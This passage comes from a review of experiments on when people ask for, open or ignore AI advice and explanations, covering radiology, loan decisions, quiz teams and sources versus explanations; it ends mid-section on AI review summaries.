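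Even the higher figure for similarity scores may overstate how much the requests helped, because people who already doubted a verdict might have rejected it without seeing the score.

### What makes people ask

Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, studied requests for advice on a more open-ended task. They asked 200 people to plan four events, such as a camping trip and a staff retreat. Before planning each one, participants rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI. They could then press a button to see a plan by GPT-4.

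Participants requested the AI's plan for 81% of the events, and 126 of the 200 requested it every time. An increase of one standard deviation in participants' confidence in the AI multiplied the odds of a request by about five, and the same increase in their self-confidence divided the odds by about five.

This way of deciding is sensible if both kinds of confidence are accurate, but the evidence that they are is weak. Colombatto and colleagues think participants who declined the advice had some insight into how complete their own plans were, but the relationship they found between self-confidence and completeness in this group could easily be due to chance. Among those who took the advice, more confident people wrote slightly less complete plans.

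The researchers had also removed one important step from each of the AI's plans. Participants who saw the AI's plan included that step 15% of the time, compared with 30% for those who declined to see it. Neither kind of confidence predicted who would include it. Since participants chose whether to see the advice, the difference may partly reflect differences between the two groups. But plans written with the advice covered more of the points in a model answer, 55% compared with 27% for plans written without it.

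A second study randomly assigned 300 people to receive AI advice or not. Receiving advice raised their confidence in both the AI and themselves. So using an AI can change the confidence that guides a user's next request, even if the user never learns whether the advice was good.

People also differ in how well they judge their own performance. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* reports that this ability is linked to how well they combine advice with their own opinion. A button for requesting advice may therefore help some users much more than others.

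### When self-doubt is a good guide

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to the idea of asking when unsure, although the radiologists in its experiment could not choose whether to see the AI's predictions. The 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimates of how likely certain abnormalities were. The researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its estimates did not improve the radiologists' average accuracy.

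The gains and losses roughly cancelled out on average. The estimates helped when a radiologist would otherwise have been unsure, and did harm when she would have been confident that an abnormality was absent. This suggests that radiologists could gain by opening the estimates only when they are unsure. But some of the pattern may come from chance variation between readings, because a radiologist who was very sure on one reading will tend to be less sure on another, with or without AI.

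A radiologist also can't judge from her own doubt how sure the AI is. The AI's estimates made radiologists less accurate when the AI was uncertain, and she would have to open an estimate to find out whether it was. A system could avoid some of this harm by withholding its uncertain estimates.

Agarwal and colleagues trace the harm to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's estimates too little weight compared with their own judgement. They also treated the estimates as independent of that judgement, even though both were based on the same image.

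The second mistake can move people in the wrong direction. Suppose an abnormality is present in 10% of X-rays. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance at 50%, while the AI's estimate is 30%. If she treats that estimate as independent evidence, she will raise her own, because 30% is well above the usual 10%. But the AI's 30% probably already reflects the shadow, so it is a reason to lower hers. In the experiment, radiologists on average raised their estimates when the AI's was between 20% and 60%, although correct reasoning would have lowered them.

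People who make this mistake will probably also misjudge which information is worth asking for. Another opinion on the same X-ray may look more informative than it is. The patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have, improved the radiologists' accuracy, reducing their average distance from the specialists' verdict by 4%. The second opinions on film reviews had a similar weakness to those on X-rays, because the participant, the AI and the other worker had all judged the same text.

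### Silencing an AI at the right time

Users may also have to decide when to stop listening to an AI. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied this in quiz tournaments with 23 experienced players in nine teams. Each team had two AI teammates that could answer some questions on their own, and a wrong answer could lose the team points. The team could mute an AI teammate for the rest of the game. Like adaptable automation, muting changes more than how output is displayed, but it also requires people to judge when the AI does more harm than good.

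Eight of the nine teams earned more points by muting than they would have by leaving the AI on. They got 79% of the largest possible gain. Their timing was poor, however. Only 9% of muting decisions came at the best moment, while 73% came too late and 18% too early. The early ones came almost ten questions too soon on average. (The paper also says that the average decision came 3.4 questions too early, which is impossible given these figures.)

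The standard is harsh because finding the best moment required knowing all the later questions and how the AI would answer them. The teams' large gains suggest that people can learn fairly well whether an AI is useful overall, even if they can't predict when it will next make a mistake.

### Can people learn to ask better?

In the dots experiment, some students practised only on easy trials, while others also practised on hard ones and learned after each trial whether they had been right. The extra practice did not make them better at seeing the motion, but it raised their request rate on hard trials from 30% to 40%. The rate on easy trials stayed at 8%. Students who had seen how badly they did on hard trials seem to have become more willing to ask for help with them.

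The benefit was small. Students got 67% of the hard trials right when they asked for advice and 59% when they didn't. If that whole difference came from the advice, asking on another 10% of hard trials would raise accuracy on hard trials by less than one percentage point.

Summaries of performance worked less well. After each block of 80 trials, some students saw how many easy and hard trials they had got right and how often they had asked for advice. The summaries had no overall effect on how often students asked. Among students who had practised only on easy trials, those who saw summaries asked less often (on 15% of all trials, compared with 24% for those who didn't). Liang and colleagues suggest that these students used the summaries to follow their own progress rather than to compare themselves with the algorithm.

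In another experiment with 65 students, the researchers told half of them that using the algorithm on hard trials could get them 70% right. These students asked on 56% of the hard trials, compared with 47% for the others, but they also asked more on the easy ones (17% compared with 11%). Neither difference was statistically significant. With so few students, the experiment could have missed a useful effect, but even those told the best strategy followed it on only about half of the hard trials.

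Feedback on individual cases may matter more when people have to learn how reliable an AI is. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that people adjusted to an AI assistant's reliability when they learned the right answer after each question. Without that feedback, the assistant's past record did not affect how much it persuaded them. In some older experiments, people learned how reliable human advisers were without feedback, but they had other clues, such as the adviser's confidence.

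The quiz teams, who could tell from the scoring whether their answers were right, also improved. On some questions, they gave their own answer and then saw answers from both AI teammates. When the two AIs disagreed, teams picked the right AI answer 27% of the time early on and 75% later. However, Gor and colleagues had no comparison group without feedback, and the topics changed between rounds.

With a chatbot, people also have to decide what kind of help to request. In *HelpCoach*, Jin, Peng and colleagues (2026) found that fewer than a quarter of programming students' questions to a chatbot specified both the concept the student needed help with and the kind of help they wanted, such as a hint or an example. The researchers then built a tool that detects vague questions and prompts students to revise them before sending.

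In one experiment, researchers trained 40 students in how to ask for help, then gave half of them a tool that also prompted them during the task. The students with the tool asked more specific questions, even when the researchers counted only their first drafts, and remembered more of the material a week later. This shows that prompts during a task can improve how people ask. The experiment did not test whether the prompts also help people recognise when to ask.

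Similar training for requests about AI advice would need cases with known answers. A hospital could let radiologists practise on old scans whose outcomes it knows, first alone and then with the AI's assessments. Working alone would show them which scans they tend to get wrong. The scans they read with the AI would have to include plenty of its mistakes, so that they could practise spotting them.

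## Why people leave useful information unopened

Training can help people who don't know when more information would be useful, but it will do less for people who would rather not have the information. Both groups leave the display closed, so a designer can't tell from a low request rate which problem to solve.

People often don't request information that would help them check an AI's output. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, more than 60% of the people who had a second-opinion button never pressed it. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) reports a user study in which chatbot users hovered over references or clicked on them less than 25% of the time on every platform. ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction was high even with systems whose references were less accurate.

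In *Not All Explanations Are Sought*, a position paper with no experiment of its own, Beretta and Rinzivillo (2026) use a framework from psychology to sort the possible reasons. They argue that before seeking an explanation, people estimate whether it will help them act, how it will make them feel and whether it will add to their understanding, and that they can get each estimate wrong. Someone who has used an AI assistant for weeks may skip its explanations because they wrongly believe they already know how it works. Someone planning their finances may skip a list of the AI's assumptions because reading it would make them anxious. These two cases call for different remedies, because the anxious planner may already know the list is useful, and telling them so won't help much.

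### Loan officers who didn't want to know

*Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that people avoid AI explanations on purpose. Participants acted as loan officers for a private US lender. According to *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026), Chan recruited 2,512 people online and showed them pairs of unemployed borrowers who had each asked for $10,000 for living expenses. An AI put one borrower's risk of default below 10% and the other's above 90%. Participants could follow the AI and fund only the low-risk borrower, or override it and fund both. The loans were real, and some participants' choices decided what the lender did.

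Some participants received a fixed bonus of $0.50, while the others received $1.00 if the loan was repaid, according to *Preference for explainable AI*, Altiorem's summary of the paper. Most people chose only whether to see an explanation of the AI's prediction, while a smaller group first chose whether to see the prediction itself. Chan's (2025) registered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, called for three versions of the explanation. One vaguely described how such a model works, another added the financial factors behind the high-risk rating, and the last also showed the effect of race and gender.

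About 80% of participants opened the prediction but only about 45% opened the explanation, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*. People whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than those on fixed pay to open the prediction, but less likely to open the explanation. Altiorem puts the second gap at 8.8 percentage points, or 19.5%, which implies a rate of about 45% in the fixed-pay group. If that rate is the share who opened the explanation, which would fit the institute's figure better, about 45% of the fixed-pay group and 36% of the repayment group opened it. If it is the share who skipped the explanation, about 55% and 46% opened it.

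In Chan's interpretation, people with money at stake chose to stay ignorant. A participant who wants the loan repaid does best to follow the AI. If she learns that it marked a borrower down for being a woman, she has to either risk her bonus or knowingly act on a biased rating. By not looking, she can follow the AI with a clearer conscience.

Two variations support this. In one, Chan replaced the borrowers' race and gender with whether their phone number was odd or even, and the gap between the pay groups almost vanished. The gap also shrank when the instructions presented the explanation as purely financial. So the people with money at stake seem to have avoided a particular kind of content, rather than being lazier or more hurried readers in general.

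Participants who learned from the explanation that race and gender had raised the predicted risk were 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat the borrowers equally, an increase from roughly 18% to 26%. If half of people skip the explanation when it is optional, and it would have had the same effect on them, making it optional cuts its overall effect to about 3.7 points. But it might have affected those people differently. Some may have skipped it because they expected it to change their minds, and others because they intended to follow the AI whatever it revealed.

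The experiment is better evidence about avoidance than about calibrated reliance. A prediction can be accurate and still rest on a factor that a loan officer finds unacceptable, so someone who overrode the AI was not necessarily correcting an error. Chan recorded whether people followed the AI, which doesn't establish whether they followed it in the right cases.

### How much avoidance is deliberate?

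Around half of the people on fixed pay also skipped the explanation, although they had no bonus to protect. On either reading of Altiorem's figures, the difference in pay accounts for only about a sixth of the skipping in the repayment group. Some people on fixed pay may have wanted to avoid an uncomfortable choice too, but many probably didn't think the explanation was worth reading.

Older experiments without AI support the same conclusion. In the classic design, a participant chooses between $6 and $5 for herself. Another player gets $1 or $5 depending on her choice. She isn't told which option is better for that player, but she can click to find out. Many people don't click, and groups who can avoid the information make more selfish choices than groups who can't. This is good evidence that making information optional can change how a group behaves overall.

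In *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns* (2021), Exley and Kessler tested how much of this avoidance protects people's image of themselves as fair. They gave the decision-maker's payoff to a third person. A participant who wanted to seem fair could then look and choose the fairer option without losing money, so she no longer needed ignorance as an excuse. Most of the avoidance remained, and across 4,626 participants, concern about image explained at most 19–34% of it. Exley and Kessler list laziness, inattention, confusion and reluctance to trade off one person's interests against another's among the possible reasons for the rest. They reached the same conclusion in the paper's 2023 version, with 6,421 participants.

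Wilful ignorance therefore seems real but fairly limited. It may still do disproportionate harm, because it is most likely when an AI's mistake or bias benefits the user and hurts someone else.

### Paying less for a more useful explanation

Chan's second experiment removed the conflict with fairness. Participants earned money for correctly predicting whether a past borrower had repaid a loan. The registered plan was for 1,000 to 1,600 people.

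In the Harvard Business School AI Institute's example, an AI had labelled a loan "high risk", and the borrower had a two-year gap in employment. Participants named the most they would pay for an explanation that revealed whether the gap was the reason for the label. The experiment used a standard method in which people buy the information at a random price if that price is no higher than their maximum, so they have no reason to misstate what it is worth to them. Participants then learned for free that the borrower had spent the gap studying full-time for a professional certificate, and named a price again.

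The free information should have made the explanation more valuable. Suppose half of such labels result from the gap and half from something else. A participant who assumes that the borrower was fired expects an 80% chance of default in both cases, so she predicts a default and is right 80% of the time, with or without the explanation. Once she knows about the certificate, she can see that the gap was harmless. The chance of default is then perhaps 20% if the label resulted from the gap, but still 80% if it resulted from something else. Without the explanation, she can't tell which case she is in and has a 50% chance of being right. With it, she can be right 80% of the time, so the explanation now adds 30 points of accuracy.

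In the experiment, however, people offered 25.6% less for the explanation after they received the free information. Perhaps they felt they now knew enough about the gap. To see why the explanation had become more useful, they had to imagine each thing it might reveal and work out what they would predict in each case. Economists call this contingent reasoning, and people are often bad at it. When participants went through this reasoning in a short tutorial, their offers rose by 23.7% instead.

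Private knowledge made Chan's participants less interested in the explanation, even when they had no motive to avoid it. This is a problem for the argument that users should choose what to see because they know things the system doesn't. A loan officer who has read that an applicant's employer is closing, for example, has a good reason to check whether the AI's rating depends on the applicant's job, but knowing about the closure may make the officer less interested in checking.

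The tutorial's success is encouraging, but it may have worked partly because participants took the hint that the explanation was valuable. It is also unclear whether they could apply the same reasoning to a new case without help.

### Asking for an explanation after a surprise

People can use a simple cue, such as surprise, to decide when to open an explanation, without working out its exact value. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, one clinician expected to click on an explanation when the AI's risk rating differed from their own impression, but probably not when the two matched.

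*Does transparency matter when an AI system meets performance expectations?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 227 single people used a fake dating site. The site told them it normally produced five "top picks", then showed them two, five or ten, along with a detailed explanation of the algorithm, a brief one or none. Detailed explanations increased trust and people's sense of understanding when the site showed more or fewer picks than promised, but brief explanations worked better when it showed five. The study is sometimes taken as evidence that people want explanations when an AI surprises them.

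Penn State's own account, *To explain or not?*, differs in reporting that a simple explanation was enough for people who got ten picks and that only those who got two needed a detailed one. It also mentions that participants could request more information, but neither account reports how often they did. Since the researchers assigned the level of explanation, the experiment mainly shows which explanations reassure a surprised user. It measured trust, not reliance, and a user can trust a dating algorithm more after reading about it without becoming better at judging its picks.

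In a study described in Smith School of Business' *Explaining Away AI Insights*, 363 business students set a nightly price for an imaginary flat, then received a recommendation to raise or lower it from either an AI or a human adviser. They could ask for an explanation before setting the final price, but only about half did, and they were less likely to ask the AI than the human. The researchers suggest that people considered the AI more competent with data but doubted that they would understand its explanation.

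In *Explanation Seeking and Anomalous Recommendation Adherence*, students were more reluctant to lower their price than to raise it, even though both changes would have increased their expected income. Cutting a price from $160 to $130, for example, pays off if it raises the chance of finding a guest from 50% to 80%. An explanation could have made this clear, but many students who asked for one kept their original price. The paper concludes that seeking explanations had a limited effect on whether people followed the advice. Because all the recommendations were good, the experiment could detect under-reliance on the advice but not over-reliance.

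Surprise is a sensible cue, but like the face-matching warnings, it fails when the user and the AI make the same mistake.

### Unread explanations on the screen

Showing every explanation by default would reach people who don't click, but it wouldn't make them read. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found this by accident in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*. Their participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, then saw an AI's prediction and, in most groups, an explanation. To identify people who weren't paying attention, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation to pick the wrong answer. Of the participants shown that instruction, 87% didn't follow it, even though they had passed an ordinary attention check.

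In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's output. They took about half as long when the AI agreed with their first answer as when it disagreed. The hidden instruction was in an easy case where the AI agreed with everyone, so 87% probably overstates how often people ignore explanations that matter. Skimming wasn't obviously careless. Final answers that took less than two seconds were right 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those that took more than 20 seconds, presumably because people spent longer on harder cases.

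So users still choose what to take in from a default display, and they seem to choose much as the HIV clinician did. Doctors may not look harder at explanations even when the advice is dangerous. In the simulation study *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, doctors paid more attention to unsafe recommendations than to safe ones, but they paid no more attention to the explanations when the advice was unsafe.

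Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* that explanations improve decisions when the algorithm is right but can make them worse when it is wrong. Leaving an explanation unopened is therefore a mistake only if reading it would have helped. Chan's second experiment was designed so that reading the explanation would help, but most everyday explanations are not designed to ensure this.

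### Remedies that keep the choice

A designer can show information by default and let users hide it. The best test of this comes from the money game rather than from AI. *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences* (Grossman, 2014) varied whether participants had to click to learn how their choice would affect the other player. Of those who had to click to find out, 45% stayed ignorant, compared with 25% of those who had to click for either option and 3% of those who had to click to stay ignorant.

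This is a very large effect for a change that removes no options. Grossman thinks that ignorance works as an excuse only if people can fall into it passively, because actively choosing it reveals their motive. Exley and Kessler point out that a new default could also work on people who are merely lazy or inattentive. The distinction hardly matters to a designer, since the same change would reach both groups.

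The information in that game was a single fact about who gets how much, which is hard to miss once it is on the screen, but an AI's explanation may take a minute to read. Going by Spillner and colleagues' results, the share of users who see an explanation could rise to 97% while the share who read it rises much less. A short default display might work better, such as one line stating that race affected the rating, with the details a click away. None of these studies tested such a display or compared an AI explanation that users can hide with one they have to open.

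Chan tested two changes that still let users choose whether to see an explanation. The tutorial raised the amount people would pay for one, and it suits users who underestimate the information's value. Presenting explanations as financial narrowed the gap between the pay groups, but it is a poor remedy for deliberate avoidance. If the explanation reveals the effect of race, users who opened it because of the label have been misled, and they may not trust the label again.

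People might have more reason to look if they had to answer to others. In another part of Chan's experiment, participants could pay a little to cut the bonus of someone who had an interest in repayment and had accepted a biased recommendation. According to Altiorem, they imposed penalties averaging 13.3% of earnings, and the penalties were 51% higher for those who had chosen not to learn whether race and gender played a part. Loan staff might therefore open more explanations if their employer recorded which ones they opened, though Chan did not test whether the threat of a penalty has this effect. Staff could also open every explanation for the record without reading any. Giving an auditor access to the explanations would avoid that problem, because the auditor could read them whether or not the loan officer wanted to know.

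## Choosing the amount, form and order of information

Persuading people to read an explanation is useful only if reading it helps them judge the AI's advice. Letting users pick from several kinds of explanation would help if some kinds expose the AI's mistakes and users choose those. But if explanations mostly make the advice more convincing, giving people more of them could increase over-reliance.

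### Exploring explanations freely

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) describes an experiment in which 306 people judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. ("XAI" means explainable AI.) Participants decided first alone, then again after seeing the prediction of an AI that was right 70% of the time.

One group saw only the prediction. The other four could also explore five kinds of explanation, such as which facts about the applicant mattered most, the smallest change that would reverse the prediction, and what the AI would predict if the applicant's details were different. They explored them in different ways:

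- Dashboard: a tab for each kind of explanation.
- Scripted chatbot: a menu of questions to click on.
- Steered chatbot: the same menu, with prompts about the facts the participant had named as most important.
- GPT-4 chatbot: free-text questions, answered by a language model that could call up the explanations.

The published averages imply these follow rates:

| | Follow rate, AI right | Follow rate, AI wrong | Accuracy | Average time |
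|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 76% | 70% | 62% | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 86% | 85% | 65% | 34 min |
| Scripted chatbot | 90% | 87% | 67% | 52 min |
| Steered chatbot | 85% | 85% | 64% | 45 min |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 87% | 93% | 63% | 62 min |

People with explanations followed the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.059), and every group did worse than the AI alone. The follow rates come from rounded figures, so differences of a percentage point or two mean little, but nothing suggests that exploring explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. People using the GPT-4 chatbot, the most flexible of the four, were significantly less likely than those using the dashboard to keep a correct first answer when the AI's advice was wrong.

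According to the paper's abstract, the chatbots gave people a better understanding of the AI than the dashboard did, but the tests showed no significant improvement. Users of the GPT-4 chatbot were significantly worse than the other three groups at naming the facts that had most influenced the AI. Yet people with the dashboard or the simpler chatbots rated the AI as easier to understand and predict than people without explanations did. He and colleagues suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people think they understand something better than they do.

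This is discouraging for user-driven exploration, but it doesn't show that the freedom to choose caused the harm. No group was given the same explanations as a fixed set, so the explanations might have had this effect even if users hadn't chosen them. The chatbot users also had to view at least two kinds of explanation before moving on.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Most other experiments assign people a form of explanation instead of letting them choose, so they are only indirect evidence about user control. They do show what people could gain from each option if they had a choice.

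Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, compared explanations with links to sources. They asked 308 people eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. An invented assistant called Theta, whose replies the researchers had prepared with real language models, was right on half of them. Some replies included an explanation, meaning a paragraph of supporting details, and some included three links. Participants agreed with Theta at these rates:

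| | Theta right | Theta wrong | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% | −11 points |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% | −5 points |
| Answer and sources | 73% | 68% | +5 points |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | +3 points |

The first two discrimination figures are negative because the researchers picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often sounded more plausible than its right ones. The differences between rows are therefore more informative than the figures themselves.

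Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Sources made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, and this difference was significant (p = 0.002). Sources therefore seem better for calibrated reliance. Once people had sources, adding an explanation increased their agreement with wrong answers by about 9 points and with right answers by 6 or 7.

Whether the explanations help depends on how often the AI is right, so these results don't show that designers should remove them. If people still followed right and wrong answers at the observed rates with an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would be 74% accurate with both explanations and sources, and 69% with sources alone. Sources alone would lead to higher accuracy only if the AI were right less than about 57% of the time.

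Participants could choose whether to open the sources, and 189 of the 308 never did. Across the whole group, people opened at least one source in about 26% of the replies that had them, and did so no more often when Theta was wrong than when it was right. When Theta was wrong, people got the right answer 37% of the time if they opened a source and 24% if they did not. People chose when to look, so opening a source may not have caused this difference. Even after opening a source, people accepted 63% of the wrong answers, although the sources were mostly accurate and relevant.

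Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted the answer. For example, one reply gave Brazil's share of South America's population as more than two thirds, but then listed populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People still agreed with 70% of these answers, compared with 83% of wrong answers with a consistent explanation (p = 0.002). With only three such questions, the contradictions may not be the whole reason for the difference.

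### More detail, more agreement

The form of an explanation can also change how often people follow the AI without helping them judge its answers. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared explanations that list important features with ones that show examples. People who saw examples switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one more often than people who saw only features. But when the AI was wrong, they kept their own right answer less often than people who saw no explanation. The estimates are imprecise, and the second difference could be anywhere from 1 to 25 percentage points.

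The clearest test of adding detail is *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), in which 240 people judged whether the prices of 16 used cars were reasonable or too high. An AI that was right on 75% of the cars gave a verdict based on photographs and technical specifications. One group saw only this verdict. A second also saw the AI's separate verdicts from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. A third saw the overall verdict with a written explanation, and a fourth saw all three verdicts, each with an explanation.

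Accuracy rose from 61.8% with the verdict alone to 63.1% with the separate verdicts, 63.9% with the explanation and 66.9% with everything. Mishra and colleagues call this accuracy "appropriate reliance", but it improved mainly because people followed a fairly accurate AI more often. People shown everything followed the AI more often than people shown only the verdict, both when it was right (77% against 68%) and when it was wrong (65% against 56%). The gap between these two rates, which shows how well people told right answers from wrong ones, barely changed, at about 12 and 13 points. If the AI had been right only half the time, the same changes in behaviour would have raised accuracy by less than one point.

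Showing the separate verdicts had an effect only when they agreed. In those cases, participants followed right advice 80% of the time, up from 71%, and wrong advice 75% of the time, up from 62.5%. The researchers had selected the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether its two verdicts agreed or not, so agreement was no reason to trust it more. Participants seem to have treated the verdicts as two independent opinions, although the same model produced both.

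When the verdicts in the car experiment disagreed, showing them made no difference, whereas Lu and colleagues found that people followed an AI less when another person contradicted it. The results may differ because one of the two verdicts in the car experiment usually still supported the overall one, and people may not have known how to interpret the other. People in neither experiment responded mainly to whether the AI was right.

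### When mistakes are cheap to find

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the effort of doing the task themselves and the benefit of getting it right. On their account, some information helps and some doesn't because an explanation reduces over-reliance if it makes checking easy enough to be worth the effort.

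In five experiments, 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations did not reduce over-reliance with easy mazes, which people could solve almost as easily as they could check the AI's answer. They did reduce it with hard mazes, where checking the AI's suggested path was much easier than finding one. Over-reliance also depended on how hard the explanation was to understand and how much money was at stake.

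The maze is a favourable case because a person who traces a path can see whether it leads to the exit. An explanation of a used car's price can describe the mileage and paint, but the buyer can't judge the price without knowing what a car like that is worth. A related problem appears in the chatbot experiment, where the researchers generated explanations by asking a language model why a given answer was correct, even when it was wrong. A fluent model can usually produce reasons for either answer, so its reasons are weak evidence of which one is right. A contradiction or an outside source can help because it gives the user something to check the answer against.

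Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, found signs that explanations can both help and harm the same decision. In their experiment, 200 people classified prices with an AI's help, with or without explanations. Explanations were directly linked to fewer cases of people abandoning a right answer for the AI's wrong one. But explanations also increased people's trust in the AI's competence and made them hold it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were linked to more of these mistakes. Those last two links are only correlations, because the researchers varied the explanations and not the attitudes, so something else may have caused the mistakes.

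The cost-benefit account also helps explain why few people opened Theta's sources. Participants spent about two minutes on a question when they opened a source and about one minute when they didn't. Suppose a right answer is worth $1 to a user, and a check would catch 60% of the AI's mistakes without causing any new ones. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the check is worth 3 cents on average, which is hardly worth an extra minute. If the AI is right half the time, as Theta was, the check is worth 30 cents. But nobody told the participants how accurate Theta was, and they got no feedback that would have shown them.

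Adding options to a menu improves discrimination only if the new options make mistakes easier to see and people choose them. Ten persuasive explanations and one useful source may even be worse than the source alone, because users can use up their limited patience on the explanations. There is a hint of this in the chatbot experiment, where people opened sources on 28% of replies without an explanation and 24% of replies with one, though the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.086).

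### Different people, different explanations

A menu of explanations can help more than a single display if people differ in what helps them. Suppose half of users gain 10 points of accuracy from explanation A and 2 from explanation B, while the other half gain 2 from A and 10 from B. Giving everyone the same explanation produces an average gain of 6 points. If users choose for themselves and 70% pick the explanation that suits them better, the average gain is 7.6 points, but if only 30% do, it is 4.4. In this example, the menu is better than a single explanation only if more than half of users choose the one that suits them better.

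Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, provide some evidence that people do differ. In their first experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each saw 12 images, and the AI was right on ten. Besides the AI's prediction and its confidence, some participants saw a heat map of the parts of the image that had influenced it, some saw similar images with the same label, and some read an explanation by a language model. Compared with judging alone, the AI's help changed their accuracy by these amounts, in percentage points:

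| | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Language model's explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Explanations that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong. Across all images, the differences between the explanations were not significant. Going by the averages, the language model's explanations were the best option with this AI, but they would be worse than showing only the AI's prediction if the AI were right less than about 58% of the time.

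People also couldn't judge the quality of these explanations well. When the AI was right but dermatologists had rated the explanation as poor, participants did better with the language model's text than with a heat map or similar images, so being easily persuaded helped them. When the AI was wrong, the text could make a false diagnosis look well founded. In one example, the AI mistook an unusual mole for melanoma, and the language model pointed out that the mole's two halves did not match.

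The second experiment tested 153 primary care physicians on a much harder task, naming the disease in a photograph. They got 11.5% right on their own and about 33% with the AI. The gain was largest when they saw only the AI's prediction (25.8 points) and smallest with the language model's explanation (17.7 points). MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.268).

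Xu and colleagues also conclude that physicians resisted the AI's mistakes, because wrong predictions hardly affected their accuracy. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because physicians who rarely get the right answer alone have few right answers to lose, and a physician who swaps her own wrong diagnosis for the AI's wrong one is no less accurate. A comparison with 320 medical students who did the same task provides better evidence. The share of people who got answers right only when the AI did was about 7 points higher among students than among physicians (p = 0.037). Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article on the version of the study that appeared in *Nature Medicine*, says more cautiously that the effect fades with clinical training but doesn't disappear.

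If expertise determines which explanation works best, a designer can choose the explanation based on users' expertise instead of asking them to choose. A hospital knows who its physicians are, so it could show them only the prediction, while a consumer app could show something else. Letting users choose would be better only if they knew something about their needs that their job title doesn't reveal.

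#### Do people pick what helps them?

People differ in what they want. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) from a user perspective* (2022), a literature review, reports that users of AI drawing tools want information on request because they want to lead the task. Users of shopping and recruitment systems want some explanations to appear automatically and others on request. The review doesn't show that satisfying these preferences improves decisions.

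People may prefer a presentation that helps them less. When Theta was wrong, participants rated how well its reply justified the answer at 5.5 out of 7 if it had only an explanation and 3.9 if it had only sources, but they were more likely to reject the wrong answer when they saw only sources. Someone who picked the more convincing of the two would therefore pick the explanation. People may also prefer more detail than they need. *Less or More* (2025) studied AI recommendations on very small screens and found that people chose a recommendation faster with structured explanations than with ordinary text, but found the structured ones slightly less satisfying (p = 0.053).

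The maze experiments are more encouraging. In the last one, Vasconcelos and colleagues measured how much people valued different explanations, and the results fitted their account that people care about how much effort an explanation saves. So people may choose well when they can easily see what an explanation does for them, as when it traces a path through a maze.

#### Matching the explanation to the user

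Few of the experiments discussed here test matching directly. The steered chatbot for loan decisions tested it in a limited way, by directing people to explanations about the facts they had thought important. It did not significantly change trust or reliance compared with the ordinary scripted chatbot. Srinivasan and Thomason's trust-based system had better results, but it chose the explanation for the user and adapted to a temporary state rather than a lasting trait.

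*Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* (2024) describes software that automatically opened explanations for learners who tend not to bother with them, instead of waiting for them to click a "why this hint" button. If they tried to close an explanation within 27 seconds, a message told them why it was worth reading and asked whether they still wanted to close it. That threshold was the median time that people who enjoy effortful thinking had spent on the explanations in an earlier study. The trial aimed to increase learners' use of the explanations and how much they learned, so it bears only indirectly on calibrated reliance. But it illustrates a difficulty with leaving the choice to users, since these learners were the least likely to open the explanations themselves.

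In an experiment with uncrewed vehicles, Tatasciore and colleagues compared letting people choose the amount of information with giving them a fixed display, and found no gain in accuracy from choosing. A similar test for forms would let one group choose between, say, sources and explanations, and randomly assign the other group to one of them. To show that choice itself helps, the first group would have to do better than people assigned to the form that works best on average, not just better than people given no explanation.

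### What people see first

The order of information can matter as much as its content. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) studied the AI summaries of customer reviews that Amazon places on its product pages. In the study, 278 people rated four products, including a camera and a dog leash, on a five-point scale. They rated each product after reading its description, again after seeing either an AI summary or four customer reviews, and a third time after seeing the other. The researchers edited real summaries to make them clearly positive or clearly negative.

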